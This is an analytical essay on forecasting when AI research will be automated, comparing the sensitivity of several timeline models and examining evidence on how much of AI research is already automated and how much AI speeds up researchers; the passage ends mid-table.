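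The first version of the AI Futures Model, which relied on time horizons alone, was very sensitive to the doubling difficulty growth factor. This is the ratio of the effort needed for one doubling of the time horizon to the effort needed for the previous one. Every doubling takes the same effort if the factor is 1, while a factor below 1 makes each doubling easier than the last, so growth is faster than exponential.

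Kwa found that changing this factor alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, with a factor of 1 giving the later date. But a factor of 1 gave 2034 with Kokotajlo's other settings, and one user of the public version of the model got 2042. So the published shift from the model's most influential input can be 5 years or 21 years, depending on the other settings.

A simplified version shows why the factor has so much power. If the first doubling takes time D and each one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

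$$T = D\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

or simply nD when d is 1. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and compare a required time horizon that is 10 doublings away with one that is 20 doublings away, about a thousand times longer.

| Growth factor (d) | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Cost of the longer requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26 months | 35 months | 9 months |
| 1.0 | 40 months | 80 months | 40 months |
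| 1.1 | 64 months | 229 months | 165 months |

With a growth factor of 0.9, every time horizon, however long, is reached within 40 months, so the required horizon hardly matters. It matters enormously if the factor is above 1. Kokotajlo wondered in December 2025 whether an Automated Coder might need a horizon of one month or 100 years, a difference of about 10 doublings. The value of settling that question depends on the growth factor, so the result of a test that varies only the required horizon would depend on the factor the modeller chose.

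The present doubling time comes second, and the required time horizon third. In the public version of the model, raising the growth factor to 0.99 puts the Automated Coder in January 2040, and raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months puts it in December 2039. Raising the required time horizon alone, even to its maximum, does not push the date to 2040. The doubling time is easier to check against data than the growth factor, because 9.5 months is more than twice the roughly four months that AI Futures Project saw in the recent trend, whereas growth factors of 0.95 and 0.99 give nearly the same trend over a few doublings.

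The AI Futures modellers have published a basic sensitivity analysis of their model, and the five main sliders on the model's website control the inputs they found most influential. The most influential inputs differ depending on which event is being forecast. The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. It also depends on how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour, for which the modellers' 90% range is 2x to 201x. Neither input has much effect on when the Automated Coder arrives.

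How sensitive a forecast is to an assumption depends on the model's structure. In the same group's earlier model, published with the *AI 2027* scenario, switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth in time horizons delayed the coding milestone by 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028. In the new model, the same switch causes a five-year delay with Kokotajlo's settings. Part of the reason is probably that in the older model, AI had a much larger effect on research before coding was fully automated, which made up for slower progress in time horizons.

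With Lifland's central inputs, the new model puts the milestone about five years later than the old one did. About two of those years came from reducing how much AI speeds up research, since the old model had ignored diminishing returns and a bug had inflated the intermediate speed-ups. One year came from treating experiment compute as an input to research, one from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one from other revised inputs. So about three of the five years came from changes in the equations, which no sensitivity analysis of the old model's inputs would have revealed.

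### Kwa's model

Kwa leaves out time horizons, and therefore the growth factor. Kwa's test was also better designed than Davidson's ranking. It plotted the median date against each input in turn while drawing the other inputs at random from their ranges, rather than fixing them at their central values. This approximates the first-order index.

Only two inputs, β and the automation slope, had much effect on the median date for automating over 99% of AI research and development. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, moves that date from 2032 to 2034. The slope moves it to 2036 only if AI needs at least 37 times as much effective compute to go from automating half of the research tasks to automating 73%.

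Labour's share in producing research matters less, even though AI adds labour and not compute. Both inputs are growing fast, and a larger share for labour means a smaller one for compute, so the two effects nearly cancel. At Kwa's growth rates of 2x a year for staff and 2.6x for compute, with the two exponents adding up to 0.9, research output grows 2.3x a year if labour's share is 0.12 and 2.2x if it is 0.35. If AI also goes from doing half of the tasks to doing three quarters within the year, the labour on each remaining task quadruples, because staff doubles while the remaining tasks halve. The two figures then become 2.5x and 2.7x.

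Kwa concluded that most of the disagreement about timelines comes from two uncertainties: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute translates into the automation of real tasks. The analysis directly supports only the second. All of Kwa's simulations start with software efficiency improving 5x a year, so they can't show how an error in that figure would change the forecast. They also all use the same compute and staffing paths.

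### Does compute growth matter less?

All three models put the largest uncertainty in how far AI has to go and how that distance maps onto real tasks. The training requirement and the FLOP gap top Davidson's list. In the AI Futures Model, the growth factor and the required time horizon matter because they set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In Kwa's model, the slope sets the distance. When the 2025 update changed inputs separately, the new requirement also moved the date more than the new growth rates did, although the change to the requirement was a larger correction.

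The evidence that compute growth matters less is weaker, because few of these analyses varied it on its own. The worked example from the basic calculation can partly make up for this. It uses a distance of 6 OOMs, a β of 0.5 and exponents of 0.25 for labour and 0.65 for compute, which gives a wait of about five and a half years with no help from AI. The table varies one input at a time, using Kwa's ranges for everything except compute growth, which has an illustrative range of 2x to 3.5x a year.

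| Input | Range | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the automation slope (1/v), starting with half of tasks automated | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2.7 to 7.6 |
| Diminishing returns (β) | 0.3 to 1 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Compute growth, for training and experiments | 3.5x to 2x a year | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Share of tasks automated today, with 1/v at 2.85 | 50% to 25% | 5.1 to 6.4 |
| Labour's share | 0.12 to 0.35 | 5.3 to 5.5 |

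The slope and β have the largest effects, as in Kwa's analysis, but compute growth matters almost as much as β. If compute affected only the size of training runs, the same range of compute growth would change the wait by 1.2 years, from 4.8 to 6.0. The effect is twice as large because researchers also need compute for experiments, so slower compute growth also slows software progress. Help from AI would bring all of these dates forward, by different amounts.

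*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. In its theoretical model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would double the wait for any given time horizon. The supporting data are two nearly straight lines on a logarithmic plot, one for compute and one for time horizons, with almost the same slope. That fits the theory, but many things in AI have grown exponentially over the same years. The data can't show whether time horizons would slow with compute until compute growth slows.

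### How far to trust the rankings

Each ranking depends on the ranges the modellers chose. Kwa let 1/v vary from 1.5 to 4.2 but noted that David Rein would put it between 2.1 and 4.2. If probability peaks in the middle of each range, the chance that 1/v exceeds 3.6, the level that pushes the median date to 2036, is about 10% on Kwa's range and 16% on Rein's. The AI Futures Model's website lets users set the growth factor above 1, which can delay the Automated Coder indefinitely, so the size of the growth factor's effect depends on the highest value the modeller allows.

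Input ranges should also fit what people already know. Davidson's simulations discarded and redrew any draw implying that AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or more than 5% of research and development. This cut the median FLOP gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 without any new measurement. An analysis that varies inputs one at a time across their full ranges has no such filter, so it may test some futures that existing evidence already rules out.

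The correlations between inputs are also guesses. Davidson assumed a strong correlation between growth in different kinds of AI spending and a medium one between the training requirement and the FLOP gap, but suspected that these were too strong and had stretched the forecast's tails. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the parameter-importance analysis "superficial", although Epoch researchers coded the model and ran the simulations.

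None of the results above shows how much of the variance in a forecast comes from each input. Davidson's 10,000 simulations would be enough to estimate this with the curve-fitting method that Jackson and colleagues applied to health data.

For one piece of Kwa's model, the published ranges are enough to work out the shares by hand. The distance from today's AI to 99% automation, in effective compute, is

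$$G = \frac{1}{v}\left(\ln 99 - \ln\frac{f}{1-f}\right)$$

where f is the share of research tasks that AI can already do. Dividing G by 2.3 converts it to OOMs. If Kwa's ranges for 1/v and f peak in the middle and the two are independent, the slope accounts for about 95% of the variance in ln G, and f for about 5%. Learning f exactly would barely narrow the estimate of the distance. This is partly because Kwa already confines f to between 25% and 50%. A forecaster unsure whether AI can do 5% of the tasks or 75% would gain far more from measuring it. Two measurements of f, taken at known levels of effective compute, would also give an estimate of the slope.

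## Measuring the share of tasks already automated

If a forecaster has settled on the shape and width of the curve from effective compute to automation, the effective compute behind one AI system and the share of tasks it can do are enough to fix the curve's position. Sliding the curve sideways until it passes through that point also moves its far end, which is the training requirement.

### From one reading to a requirement

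In Davidson's model, the share of tasks AI can automate rises from 1% to 20% over 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and from 20% to 100% over another 4. The original requirement of 10^36 FLOP for 100% therefore put the 20% mark at 10^32 and the 1% mark at 10^30, far beyond any AI of the time. On default settings, AI reaches 1% only around 2029. That date comes from a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there a public tracker depicting at what dates AI has*, where someone asked how the fraction had changed over the years. The only reply cited the model's output rather than a measurement.

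The 2025 update of the model put the systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP and assumed that they could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. If each doubling of the share between 1% and 20% takes the same amount of extra compute, 2.5% lies 0.6 OOMs above the 1% mark, and 5.4 of the 6 OOMs remain:

$$10^{27} \times 10^{\,6 \,-\, 2\,\frac{\log_{10} 2.5}{\log_{10} 20}} \approx 2 \times 10^{32}$$

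The new requirement is 3.7 OOMs below the old one, hence the eight-year change in the forecast. The same sum with other readings gives:

| Share of tasks that AI of 10^27 FLOP can do | OOMs still to go | Training requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0 | 10^33 FLOP |
| 2.5% | 5.4 | 2×10^32 FLOP |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3×10^31 FLOP |

A tenfold disagreement about the share of tasks already automated changes the compute requirement by only 1.5 orders of magnitude, so someone who doubts the 2.5% estimate would have to think it is off by a very large factor to return to a requirement of 10^36.

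The 10^27 figure is also an estimate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3×10^25 FLOP by the standard formula, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Adjusting for three-fold algorithmic progress a year since 2022 raises this to 5×10^26. The update's estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, 5×10^26 and 10^27, are based on guesses of each model's size from the price of using it. Starting from 5×10^26 instead of 10^27 halves every requirement in the table, which is probably why the update also gives 5×10^32 for the 1% case.

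A single measurement of the automated share does not show how wide the curve is. The update's conservative scenario combines a 1% share with a gap of 8 OOMs, which gives a compute requirement of 10^35. Its aggressive scenario combines a 10% share with a gap of 4.5 OOMs, which gives about 2×10^30 if both parts of the gap shrink in proportion. The two requirements are nearly 5 OOMs apart, and the difference in share accounts for only 1.5 of them.

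A forecaster can accept the 2.5% and still keep the requirement of 10^36 by widening the gap from 6 OOMs to 10. About 6.7 of those would lie above the 20% mark, within the range of 1 to 8 that Davidson thought plausible for that stretch. So the 2.5% figure lowers the requirement only for someone who trusts the 6-OOM gap more than the 10^36 requirement. Trusting the gap more is a choice, though it seems a reasonable one, because Davidson's requirement came from comparisons with the brain and the gap partly from comparisons between AI systems.

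### What counts as an automated task

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the full-length work behind the 2023 summary, defines the fraction by going down to the smallest subtasks of people's work and weighting each one by what people earned doing it in 2020:

$$w_T = \frac{\sum_i \text{pay earned by person } i \text{ while doing } T}{\sum_i \text{pay earned by person } i}$$

A laboratory might employ ten engineers, who each earn $300,000 a year and spend 60% of their time writing code, and two senior researchers, who each earn $1 million and write none. Coding would take half of the working hours but only $1.8 million of the $5 million payroll, so its weight would be 36%. The same report also gives a stricter definition, in which a task's weight is the percentage by which research output would rise if people did 1% more of it. The two definitions agree if the laboratory divides its staff's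 time efficiently.

Davidson counts AI as able to do a task if it can "readily" do it, meaning that an organisation would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work around the AI, and could finish within a year if it made this a priority. No organisation needs to have done so yet. Davidson uses the word "automate" only when there are also enough chips to replace everyone doing the task.

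Davidson fixes the weights at their 2020 values because automation changes them. Once machines can produce something cheaply, its share of spending tends to fall, as it did with food, while tasks that still need people take up more of the total. If the weights were kept up to date, AI could keep taking over tasks while the measured fraction barely changed.

Research and the wider economy also have separate fractions of automated tasks. In Davidson's default settings, AI can do about 20% of AI research tasks by the time it can do 6% of tasks in the wider economy. A measurement of freelance or office work therefore can't be used directly in a model like Kwa's, whose f covers only research.

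Davidson concedes that evaluating precise claims about the fraction will be very hard and that any attempt would involve "many arbitrary judgment calls", though this doesn't make the quantity meaningless. For example, an AI may be able to write a presentation from a suitably formatted plan, but somebody has to produce that plan, and the assessor must decide whether doing so is worthwhile for a company. Automating one task can also standardise the work around it and make the next task easier to automate. The same AI could then do more tasks after two years of use than on the day of its release, which a curve that depends only on effective compute cannot represent.

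### Inventories, usage and code

The method closest to the definition is a task inventory, in which researchers take a list of workers' tasks and judge whether AI could do each one. One recent classification covers 23,850 task-activity pairs across 923 occupations in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Three language models rated each pair on how much thinking it takes, how hard it is to deploy AI there and how far regulation restricts it, and the researchers checked the ratings against stronger models. By their count, 40.2% of US labour time goes to tasks whose cognitive demands AI can already meet.

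The 40.2% figure depends heavily on the researchers' cutoff, which counted everything up to and including "contextual judgment" as within reach. Because the ratings describe the tasks, the figure is a considered opinion about AI, not a record of how it performed on them. Inventories also count parts of jobs. Davidson quotes an older finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but could fully automate few occupations.

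Usage data record which tasks people give to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, for instance, sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by the occupational task each one resembles. This avoids guessing what AI could do, but it measures only shares of conversations. If a third of conversations concern programming, AI doesn't necessarily do a third of programming, and programming doesn't necessarily make up a third of what AI could do. Broader adoption figures measure f even less directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, but someone who asks a chatbot one question a month may count as an adopter.

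AI's market value gives a rougher check. World GDP is about $100 trillion and about half of it goes to workers, so AI that did 1% of their work would be worth about $500 billion a year. In 2023 Davidson found valuations of the AI market between $10 billion and $100 billion, and concluded that AI could do less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The 2025 update applied the same idea to research. A researcher on $500,000 a year earns about $42,000 a month, so if AI can do 1% of the job, an employer should be willing to pay around $400 a month for it. Both checks understate the share of tasks AI can do if customers have yet to adopt what it can already do, or if competition keeps the price of AI well below its value.

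For AI research, the most tempting statistic is the share of code that AI writes, because a company can count it automatically. Converting it into f takes two downward adjustments. First, it must be multiplied by coding's weight in the work, which was 36% in the laboratory above, so if AI wrote 90% of the code, it would account for at most 32% of the work. Second, engineers' pay for "writing code" also covers deciding what to write, reading it and finding out why it fails, so the true figure would be lower.

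The other problem is that AI's share of the code depends on how much code is written in total. Suppose engineers used to write 100 lines a day. If they still write 100 while AI adds 900, AI writes 90% of the code but has replaced none of their work. If AI instead writes 90 of the original 100, its share is also 90%, but it has replaced 90% of their work. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much code the laboratory would have written without AI.

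### Tests on paid work

The most direct evidence comes from giving AI jobs that people paid for and checking the results. The strictest of these tests is the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and a little under $600 each.

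An AI agent does each project from beginning to end, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. According to Scale Labs, three evaluators independently mark the work as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard, and the majority decides, with 94.4% agreement. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that meet or exceed the standard.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the 2026 results, reports that the newest models do substantially more of the work than their predecessors.

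| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Cowork software | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

These figures are from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, according to which the latest results came less than eight months after the launch. The evaluators scored Fable 5 on only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before they had finished. It passed about 35, and its rate would still be 14.6% if it had failed every project they didn't score. Developers have released stronger models since.

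Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this test along with APEX-Agents and OpenAI's GDPval, in which professionals compare AI's work with an expert's. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, with the client's needs already decided and written down.

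That makes such tests overstate AI's abilities. The Remote Labor Index also understates them in one respect, because it gives no credit for partly completed projects, whereas Davidson's fraction counts subtasks. If every project had ten steps and AI's chances of getting each one right were independent, a pass rate of 16.1% would correspond to AI doing 83% of the steps, and the original 2.5% to 69%.

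The choice between counting projects and counting steps matters most when the two scores are used to estimate the automation slope, v. On Kwa's S-shaped curve, the log-odds of the fraction, ln(f/(1−f)), rise by v each time effective compute grows by a factor of e. If effective compute was growing by Kwa's 13x a year, its logarithm rose by 1.7 over the eight months between the scores. When the 35 passes are counted by project, the log-odds rose by 2.0, so 1/v is about 0.85, below Kwa's range, which starts at 1.5. When the same passes are counted by step, the log-odds rose by only 0.8, so 1/v is about 2.1, well inside the range.

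There is some reason to prefer the higher one. Davidson points out that people who build benchmarks choose tasks that suitably challenge current AI, so the tasks vary much less in difficulty than real work does. AI's benchmark scores will therefore tend to rise faster than the share of real work it can do. Better software around the models may also have raised the scores without any increase in effective compute. Still, the rise is evidence against the very wide gap needed to keep a requirement of 10^36 plausible. Going from 2.5% to 16.1% takes 1.2 OOMs on Davidson's curve and 2.1 with a gap of 10 OOMs, while eight months at Kwa's rate supply about 0.7.

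### Why the figures disagree

An inventory gives 40%, the Remote Labor Index gives 16%, and Kwa's guess for AI research in January 2026 was 25% to 50%. These could all be correct because they measure different things. The 40% covers pieces of all jobs, while the 16% covers whole freelance projects.

Adoption lags behind capability, so usage figures should be lower than the fraction Davidson defined. But they can also be higher, because people use AI for things they would never have paid anyone to do. For example, an analyst who used to make two charts for a report may now ask AI for thirty and still choose the two by hand. A usage survey would show AI making nearly all the charts, but measured by 2020 wages, making charts was a small part of the work and choosing them was most of it.

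If AI does a cheap task far more often than people ever did, the extra work may help research by more than the task's old weight suggests. Uplift already includes that benefit, so a forecaster who also counts it in f will count it twice.

New tasks cause the opposite error. Checking the work of AI agents was hardly anyone's job in 2020, so a list fixed in that year leaves it out, and people would still have work to do even if AI could do 100% of the list. *GATE* acknowledges the same weakness, since its list of tasks never changes although new ones could appear as automation proceeds. Davidson replies to this objection that a new task is really an old, unautomated one in a new setting, and that his model already lets unautomated tasks grow in importance. Checking an agent's code does resemble checking a colleague's, but Davidson calls the reply a "dodge" and admits that the objection makes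 the whole abstraction less useful.

### What a better figure would be worth

How far the date moves depends on how unsure the forecaster is about the share already automated. In the worked example, it moved by 1.3 years across Kwa's range of 25% to 50%. For a forecaster whose range is 5% to 75%, with 1/v at 2.85, the distance to 99% automation is 9.3 OOMs at the low end and 4.3 at the high end. At 1.1 OOMs a year, that is a difference of four and a half years, before counting any help from AI.

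Sampling error is a minor problem. Fable 5's score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which shifts the distance by only a quarter of an OOM. The mismatch between instruments has more than six times that effect, because putting f at 40% instead of 16% shortens the distance by 1.5 OOMs. If the gap between those two readings reflects independent errors of the same size, each error has an SD of about 0.9 in log-odds. The formula for noisy measurements then implies that one such reading would remove only about a fifth of Kwa's uncertainty about f (treating 25% to 50% as an 80% interval), and f accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the distance. The same reading would remove three quarters of the uncertainty about f for the forecaster with the wide range. Two readings allow only a rough estimate of the error, and neither concerns AI research, so the error for Kwa's purposes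 is probably bigger.

More freelance projects wouldn't help much with that, but a study Davidson listed among the report's open questions would. It would ask AI researchers what they do all day, estimate how long each kind of task takes, and establish which tasks current AI could profitably do. Such interviews take weeks or months. The answer would go out of date quickly, given that the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in eight months, but an old result would still help locate the curve as long as we know the effective compute of the AI it describes. Repeating the study with the same questions a year later would give the curve's slope.

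Outsiders can run tests on freelance work if they have access to the models, which they sometimes don't, as the 22 projects missing from Fable 5's score show. For research tasks, outsiders depend on the AI companies, which know what they pay their researchers, how those researchers spend their time and which internal models they use. A company could do the whole study without publishing any of its research, since the result is a list of task types with a percentage for each.

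## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A company that can't count the tasks AI does for its researchers can still ask how much more those researchers get done. Forecasters call that factor uplift. Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published, ties it to the automation fraction f:

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

Automation multiplies the labour on each remaining task by this same factor, so AI that can do half the tasks has the same effect as doubling the staff. An uplift of 4x corresponds to 75% automation, and 20x to 95%. Kwa's range for January 2026, 25% to 50% of research tasks, corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x.

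The formula assumes that AI's share of the work takes no time and that extra effort on one task can't make up for neglecting another. If AI did 60% of the tasks at five times human speed, the uplift would be 1.9x, while the formula gives 2.5x.

### Twice the staff or twice the speed

Uplift has several meanings, and people often quote a figure without saying which one they mean. Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Parallel uplift is the factor by which a company would have to multiply its staff, with no AI, to be as productive as it is now. Serial uplift is the factor by which everyone would have to work faster instead. A given serial uplift is worth more than the same parallel uplift, because additional staff have to divide up the work and wait for each other. In the AI Futures Model, serial uplift is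 the square root of parallel uplift.

Kwa's formula gives parallel uplift, so an employee's report of "4x" implies 75% automation if the employee means staff numbers. If the employee means speed, it implies a parallel uplift of 16x, or 94% automation.

A third meaning is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This tends to give the biggest number, because people with AI take on work they would not otherwise have done. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast but producing only 1.4x to 2x as much value, depending on the question's wording. Value is closer to the right input for a timeline model.

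### From uplift to a date

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a way to get from uplift to a date with three numbers. These are today's coding uplift (u), the uplift that an Automated Coder would give (U), and the number of months that u − 1 takes to double (D):

$$\text{months to Automated Coder} = D \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

The forecasters track u − 1, the part of the uplift that AI adds, because useless AI gives an uplift of 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, has median estimates of 5 months for D, 2x for u and 20x for U. At those medians, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

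| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today of 1.2x | 33 |
| Uplift today of 4x | 13 |
| Uplift at Automated Coder of 32x | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 |

The 32x in the fourth row is the median from the full AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo uses a lower figure because that model doesn't account for the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people. The choice shifts the forecast by only four months. Today's uplift matters more, since going from 1.2x to 4x takes 3.9 doublings of the uplift above 1x, while going from 20x to 32x takes 0.7.

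Kwa's formula shows why u − 1 should grow exponentially. If uplift is 1/(1−f), then u − 1 equals f/(1−f), the odds that AI can do a given task. On Kwa's S-shaped curve, u − 1 doubles at regular intervals as long as effective compute grows at a constant rate, and the automation slope v can be estimated from the doubling time.

At 13x a year, Kwa's range for 1/v (1.5 to 4.2) gives doubling times of 4.9 to 13.6 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the very fast end of that range, although the comparison isn't exact because Kokotajlo's figure is for coding and Kwa's is for all of AI research. Measuring uplift twice therefore gives the slope, which accounted for most of the uncertainty in Kwa's estimate of the distance to 99% automation. In the full AI Futures Model, the doublings also speed up near the end because the coding curve rises toward 105%.

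### What experiments have found

Researchers can measure uplift by randomizing when people may use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers working on mature software projects they had known for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

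A slowdown means an uplift below 1, and the three-parameter formula gives no result for such values. The slowdown does suggest that uplift in early 2025 was small, though few forecasters would read it as evidence that AI gave no help inside AI companies, where the code is newer and people know the tools better.

METR started a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), an uplift of 1.2x. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), an uplift of 1.04x. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

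The researchers think these figures are too low, because the people who benefited most from AI did not take part. Some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

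Kokotajlo uses 1.04x as roughly a lower bound on coding uplift, which gives 45 months to an Automated Coder in the formula. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, put the overall speed-up at 6%, and at 20% after deliberately giving more weight to the kinds of developers and tasks that were probably missing. The reweighting alone brings the date forward by about nine months. When uplift (u) is near 1x, small errors in it cause large errors in the date, because u − 1 is then small. A 10% error in u changes u − 1 by about 60% when u is 1.2, and by about 13% when u is 4.

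All participants in the newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), could use AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8x.

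The ratio between two models' values of u sets an upper limit on D, the doubling time of u − 1, even though it doesn't give u itself. If Opus 4.6 multiplied people's output by some factor above 1 and Fable 5 multiplied it by 1.8 times that factor, then u − 1 grew at least 1.8-fold between them. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, so D would be at most 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6 multiplied output by 1.5, D would be 2.3 months.

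This was a pilot with a single task. An AI agent can easily measure and improve a program's running time by trial and error, so the gap between the two models is probably smaller across a researcher's whole job. But unlike every other figure for uplift, the limit on D doesn't depend on an estimate of what people could do without AI.

### What staff report

Surveys are much cheaper. In September 2025, Anthropic asked 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding agent, about Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their median answer was 1.25x. Seven months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a geometric mean of 4x from a Slack poll of 130 people.

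Taken literally, the survey answers imply that u − 1 rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures forecasters estimate 3.5 months after adjusting for Mythos Preview being ahead of the long-run trend in Anthropic's models. They expect employees to exaggerate, but this would make the doubling time look much too short only if the exaggeration grew between the two surveys.

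That argument depends on the two surveys being comparable, but they differ in who answered and in how the company averaged the answers. Asking only heavy users in 2025 probably raised the first figure, which would mean that true growth was faster than the two figures imply. But 130 people replying on Slack may take "productivity" to mean anything from typing speed to the company's rate of progress. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the sample size and how the questions were framed.

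After Mythos Preview came out, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the serial uplift was 1.55x. Greenblatt thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Under the AI Futures rule for converting serial uplift to parallel uplift, 1.55x serial corresponds to about 2.4x parallel, which implies 58% automation.

METR asked its 349 respondents the same question about three dates. Their median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5x for March 2027. Around 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven people claimed gains of 10x or more. METR could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were, gave the lowest answers of any group.

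### What company records imply

Companies can count some outputs directly. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8x as much code per day as in 2024, and called this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) worked out what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic production function gives

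$$\text{serial uplift} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The estimated speedup barely depends on how well code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers spend less of their time coding, so an 8x rise in code output means AI made each hour of coding perhaps 23x as productive and freed a great deal of time for other work. If it substitutes well, researchers code nearly all day, and the same rise requires only about a 4x gain per hour. Kwa gets a speedup of 2.75x in the first case and 3.07x in the second.

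Other assumptions affect the estimate more. If AI helps less with important code than with routine code, the estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. If AI also writes 1.83 lines where a person would write one, a rough figure from the first METR trial, it falls to about 2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x from coding agents alone and notes that others at METR disagree.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study outside the AI companies in which developers with AI wrote much more code than others but didn't release proportionally more new software. Epoch AI tracked 41 contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated the effort behind each day's work. The share of days with work worth at least 12 hours of effort rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch researchers call this suggestive because they can't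 compare it with what the same engineers would have done without AI.

Another method infers the speedup from how fast a company's models are improving. METR assessed Anthropic's progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9x the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. The estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under other reasonable choices of analysis, and was 1.4x when METR included other developers' models.

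In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2x and described a speedup above 2x as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

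Estimating uplift from acceleration requires an assumption about how much labour matters. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that algorithms provide two thirds of AI progress, and that their growth is proportional to serial uplift to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. Under this rule, the 1.7x acceleration that Lifland and Halstead attribute to AI means algorithms are improving 2.05x as fast, which requires a serial uplift of 3.7x. But Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would imply uplifts of 2.8x and 11x. So even an exact measurement of acceleration would leave uplift uncertain by a factor of about four.

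METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is also disputed, though METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments too. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below half. If AI accounts for half of a doubling, it provides a 1.5x acceleration, and Greenblatt's rule gives a serial uplift of 2.8x instead of 3.7x.

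### How fast uplift is growing

The evidence on D is a little less scattered than the evidence on u, at least at the fast end.

| Evidence | Uplift, earlier and later | Doubling time of u − 1 | Wait from 2x to 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
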